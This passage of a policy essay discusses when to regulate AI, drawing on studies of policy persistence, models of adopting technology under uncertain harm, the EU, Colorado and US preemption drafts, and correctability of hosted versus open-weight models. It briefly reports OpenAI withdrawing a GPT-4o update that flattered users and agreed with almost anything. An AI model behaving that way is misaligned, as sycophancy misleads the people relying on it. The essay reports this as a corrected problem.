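Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. Interest peaks around the vote, then politicians and campaigners move on and nobody revisits the result. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds about a policy once they had it, or that having a policy increased support for it over time. That doesn't fit well with Coate and Morris's model, in which a policy lasts because firms invest in reliance on it. Both accounts could be right about different policies, since on most ballot questions no single firm has a fortune at stake.

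For AI, the reasons policies persist matter more than the overall estimate of persistence. Policies that attracted a lot of news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected many people, were less persistent, and AI is heavily covered. Persistence also seemed weaker where politicians could bargain over the details. When a tax or a bill in Congress failed, a weaker version often passed later. An AI safety law is more like one of those bills than a yes-or-no ballot question, so an early defeat might lead more often to a weaker rule than to no rule.

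Local votes on land conservation show a similar pattern over a shorter period. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 votes in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012, mostly on whether to borrow or raise taxes to preserve open land. They also compared narrow wins with narrow losses. Over the next five years, places that had narrowly lost held about 0.47 more votes on the subject and passed about 0.28 more measures than places that had narrowly won.

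Most municipalities that lost the first vote had not reversed the defeat within five years. By Gill and colleagues' own count, nearly half tried again and a little over a quarter succeeded, so their phrase "often reversed" is generous. On average, the municipalities that lost never caught up in conservation funding. Some that won a later vote may also have won too late to preserve farms that developers had already built on.

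Neither study covers the regulation of new technologies, so applying them to AI means assuming that their findings carry over. But together they suggest that the usual slogans are wrong. A government that misses its first chance to regulate will probably get another, but missing the first will make it noticeably less likely to succeed.

The persistence of early rules is also the best reason to wait before writing them. Congress gave online platforms their immunity in 1996, before anyone knew what the platforms would become, and that immunity is still law. A legislature that writes AI rules today must define a technology whose definition keeps changing. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its official definition of an AI system in November 2023 (Neuillé, 2025, *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*). Early rules can also favour companies that are already large. Google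 can afford a compliance department more easily than a company of ten people, and the first firms to have lobbyists may get standards that suit their products.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

How fast a society should adopt AI depends partly on how people learn whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn this as time passes. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If a disaster does happen, some industries will be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

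An industry should therefore adopt the new technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. That expected loss falls as years pass without a disaster, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find, to their surprise, that a faster-improving technology usually calls for slower adoption if its potential damage is large. The potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits that would follow if the technology proved safe.

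Joshua Gans assumes the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, people can learn about a technology's dangers only once it is in use, and the more it is used, the more likely they are to discover any danger.

A made-up example, simpler than either model, shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it also does harm worth 30 in each period it is in use. The government can allow it now or wait one period.

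If the government allows the technology now, the expected result in the first period is 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2, but by the end of the period everyone knows whether the technology is dangerous. If the government can then withdraw a dangerous technology, it has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second period, and the expected total is −2 + 6 = 4. If it can't, it also has a 40 per cent chance of losing 20, and the expected total is −2 + 6 − 8 = −4.

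Now suppose the government waits. If time alone reveals the danger, it allows the technology in the second period only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If only use reveals the danger, the government learns nothing by waiting. It still expects the technology to do more harm than good, so it never allows it and gains nothing.

| How people learn of the danger | Allow now, can withdraw later | Allow now, can't withdraw later | Wait |
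|---|---|---|---|
| With time | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| Only from use | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Allowing the technology at once is best only if people learn from use and the government can still withdraw it. Gans reaches a similar conclusion, and his case for fast adoption is much weaker if adoption is irreversible. He also considers partial adoption, in which the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of possible use that the government allows. If the risk in the example were 30 per cent instead of 40, and withdrawal were impossible, the government would do best to allow a little under 60 per cent of possible use at first and the rest only if no danger appeared.

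In the models, reversibility depends only on the technology, but Callander points out that it also depends on politics. As the industry grows, the government may lose the political power to withdraw a product, even if it could technically do so overnight. In the table, this would move a government from the second column to the third without any change in the technology. This possibility makes Gans's recommendation riskier, even if Gans is right about how people learn.

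People discover AI's harms in different ways. A weakness that lets someone extract dangerous instructions can show up in a laboratory, but slow effects on children's learning show up only after children have used AI for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of discovery, including side effects that become visible only when enough people have used a technology for long enough.

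Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adjustable speed limit, a cap on how much a company can scale up its technology in a given period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in, or stops raising it if the evidence is bad. They prove that in their model this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned privately or how much it stands to gain. A company that goes slower than the limit may know something the regulator doesn't, and society is no worse off for its caution. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway.

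That last result depends on a regulator who serves only the public. A real regulator would face pressure from a company with millions of customers waiting, just when the evidence justified stopping. The regulator would also have to choose what to measure, because a cap on users would not restrain a dangerous model that few people use, and a cap on computing power would miss a small model that teenagers use compulsively.

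### China, the European Union and Colorado

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. In November 2022 its internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic text, images and sound. The rules required companies to label such content and tell users about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules had been adequate for a niche technology, but Neuillé argues that they were soon inadequate for a widely used one, and that even their terminology was obsolete. New measures that used the term "generative AI" took effect in August 2023.

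This is a poor example of early rules doing lasting damage. The regulator fixed the problem in less than nine months by adding to the first rules, without repealing them, and later Chinese rules on labelling AI content built on those first rules. But the same agency wrote both the first rules and the additions, and it needed no vote in a legislature. To correct mistakes as quickly, a democracy would have to give an agency similar power, which many legislators would dislike for good reasons.

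The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, when few people had used a capable chatbot. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, so it had no obvious place for a model that could do almost anything. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the law in 2024.

In 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one of the reasons. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 and then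 August 2025. The bodies missed both deadlines. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The delay was partly the fault of the law's design, which relied on standards that did not exist. But European companies also lobbied for it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. It is hard to say how much of the delay they caused, because the missing standards were a good argument for a pause and a respectable reason for the Commission to agree.

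The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the revision delayed the rules without fixing this. Others will object to the delay itself. The act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their makers significantly change the design, so a later start probably exempts more systems.

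The rest of the act has held up better. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of its other rules since August 2026. The revision also expanded the restrictions to cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a European research project. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

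In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but he said he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators consulted the companies, consumer groups and unions, who could not agree on how to divide responsibility between those who make the software and those who use it. In August 2025, after an attempt at a broader rewrite failed, the legislature postponed the start to the end of June 2026.

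The pressure to delay the European and Colorado laws came from companies, some of which sold AI and many of which bought it, and from politicians who worried about losing investment. Users played little part. Adoption may have contributed indirectly, because when more businesses use AI, more of them have a reason to object to a law about it. Both laws also had real drafting faults, which make a law much easier to lobby against.

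The EU and Colorado's legislators both postponed rules that had not yet taken effect, while the EU kept the duties that had. Coate and Morris's model suggests that firms still waiting for a strict law benefit from another delay because they have not yet rearranged their business around it. A long run-up gives companies time to get the law changed as well as to prepare for it. This pattern rests on two cases, though, and the duties that survived in Europe may simply have been easier to comply with.

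### State laws and the drafts in Congress

In the United States, states have passed most of the AI laws, and Congress spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to override them. In June, six House members, three from each party, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not those on how people use or deploy them.

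In exchange, the draft sets its own safety rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, said that safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. But a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data would lose its force.

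Colorado's law shows how hard it is to apply the distinction between development and use. The law mostly governs how employers and lenders use software, so it would probably survive. But it also puts duties on the software's makers, and a court might have to decide whether those duties count as regulating development.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling, stopping states from dealing with new harms. Supporters of a single national standard reply that a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state. That argument is stronger for rules about how AI is developed than for rules about how it is used.

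A three-year override of state AI laws could also last much longer than three years. In 1998 Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It then renewed the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016, long after the internet had stopped needing protection, if it ever had. AI companies would have the same incentive to ask for an extension, and they would have had three more years to grow. But a temporary override wouldn't repeal the state laws, so they would come back into force if Congress did nothing.

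*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Reuters report on talks over a stronger bill between the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. This bill, too, would override state laws. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

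The House draft was also at an early stage, because its sponsors had released it for comment before introducing it. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again, with Democrats in control. They may be less willing to override state laws, or may ask for more in return.

Widespread use of AI had evidently not made strict rules unthinkable by 2026, when most working-age Americans already used generative AI. Leading members of both parties were considering drafts that included a power to block new models, which goes well beyond anything in the state laws the drafts would replace. But passing a federal rule appears to require removing state rules, and Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that this trade would last a long time. The quality of the federal rule therefore matters more than its date. A weak national law that also stopped the states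 from acting could do more to prevent later regulation than another year without a law.

### Correcting a model after release

AI looks unusually easy to correct compared with old cars and refrigerators, which stayed in use for years after the rules changed. A company that hosts its own model and offers it over the internet can change it for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said.

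A government regulating hosted AI has a few large companies to deal with, as New York did when it made Airbnb responsible for illegal listings. A rule can apply to every hosted model already in use on the day it takes effect, because companies can update old models without visiting customers. Legislators have no technical need to exempt existing products, so including a grandfather clause is a political choice.

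There are limits to this. The company controls the model, so a government needs the legal power to make it act. A faulty update also reaches everyone at once. An overnight change to the model leaves in place whatever customers have built around it. A hospital that has reorganised its work around one model may need months to check that the replacement is safe for its patients. An update cannot undo the harm to people who have already acted on bad advice.

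Open weights are different because, once a developer publishes them, people can store copies in any country, run them on their own machines and pass them on. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often cheaply. If a regulator later finds that the model is dangerous, the developer can delete its own copy but can do little else. Chemicals are a better comparison here than cars, though open weights are in some ways harder to control. A government that bans a chemical can stop production and wait for the stock to run out, but copying a file doesn't use it up.

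Open models have advantages, including for safety. Outside researchers can examine them closely, and customers don't depend on a single company that might change the product without asking. Most people also move on to newer models, so an old one that is merely biased or unreliable will probably fall out of use. A regulator can pressure the big download sites and cloud companies, which would stop casual users but not a determined criminal, who needs only one copy.

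For open models, then, a rule's effect depends on whether it comes before a model's release, not on how many people already use AI. A rule that requires testing before release can still apply fully to next year's models, even though it comes too late for last year's. Governments therefore get a new chance to regulate with each generation of models, which asbestos regulators never had. That chance doesn't help if the first really dangerous model is released before the rule takes effect, or in a country without one.

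A hosted model can become an open one if somebody steals the weights. Roll Call reports that the House draft would require large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights. This is one of the few safety rules that there is little reason to delay. Legislators can know that theft would be irreversible without knowing what AI will do to society, and companies have their own reasons to want their weights protected.

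### Keeping later control possible

If nobody yet knows the right rules, a government can at least keep the power to make them later. This was Collingridge's answer to his dilemma, and several recent proposals apply it to AI.

One option is to give an agency standing powers over AI before anyone knows exactly how it should use them. Callander favours a new agency only for AI. It could write and revise rules without a new act of Congress each time, and the industry would struggle to get its powers repealed, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A more modest version would assign AI to one existing agency, so that companies can't shop around for the friendliest regulator. Congress would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency, which could affect its rules as much as the wording of the law. After the Supreme Court's recent rulings, the law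 would have to state the agency's powers plainly, or judges may decide that it has none over anything important.

Callander acknowledges the danger that the industry will capture such an agency. An agency that deals only with AI companies and needs staff who understand AI will hire many people who used to work for those companies or hope to. A president could also decline to use the agency's powers, even if the Senate's 60-vote rule protects them from repeal. Callander asks how finance might have developed if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. But in 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau to stop most of its work and tried to dismiss most of its staff, although Congress had not repealed any of its powers.

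Compulsory incident reporting would shorten the time between a harm and its discovery. For CFCs and leaded petrol, that time was much longer than the political fight that followed. Reporting costs little and doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. But companies would be reporting on themselves, and Callander and Li's work on the difficulty of getting information from firms suggests that many would report as little as they could. Reports also suit sudden events better than slow ones. A company can report that its model helped someone break into a bank, but a gradual decline in a generation's writing has no single incident to report. And information alone may change nothing. American supplement makers must report serious harms to the FDA, but the agency still doesn't have to evaluate a product before it goes on sale.

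According to Freitas-Groff, bad laws survive because legislators forget about them. Review dates would make legislators return to these laws. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. The Montreal Protocol, which is reviewed regularly, is the best example of this approach.

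Scheduled reviews favor companies, which have years to prepare their lobbying, while the public's attention will have moved on by then. Delay helps the companies if a safety rule expires unless legislators renew it, but it helps the people the rule protects if the rule stays in force until legislators change it. An override of state laws works the other way, because the states regain their powers when it expires. Legislators who want to keep later control possible should therefore put expiry dates on exemptions and overrides, and review dates without expiry on safety rules. Companies would reasonably object that this is biased against them, and a bad safety rule could then stay in force after it stopped being useful, as the ban on cyclamate did.

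Callander's more radical idea is to prevent market power from becoming political power. A government could require different companies to do different parts of the business, so that the richest firms did not also have the most workers and the most sympathetic public image. For AI, this might mean separating the companies that build models from those that sell applications based on them. Callander thinks even the choice of which to regulate would influence how the industry divides. Firms with different interests would then lobby against one another, giving legislators information that a united industry would withhold.

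The AI industry has already partly divided without such a law, and rival companies have funded opposing super PACs. But separate companies can still act together, as cryptocurrency firms did when they pooled their money in Fairshake. Splitting firms up could also make their products worse or more expensive, particularly if the people who build a model are best placed to make its applications safe. The plan is meant for a government that fears the industry will become too strong to regulate, yet breaking up the largest companies is about the hardest thing such a government could attempt. If Callander is right about the race, the government would have to do it soon, before the industry is strong enough to stop it.
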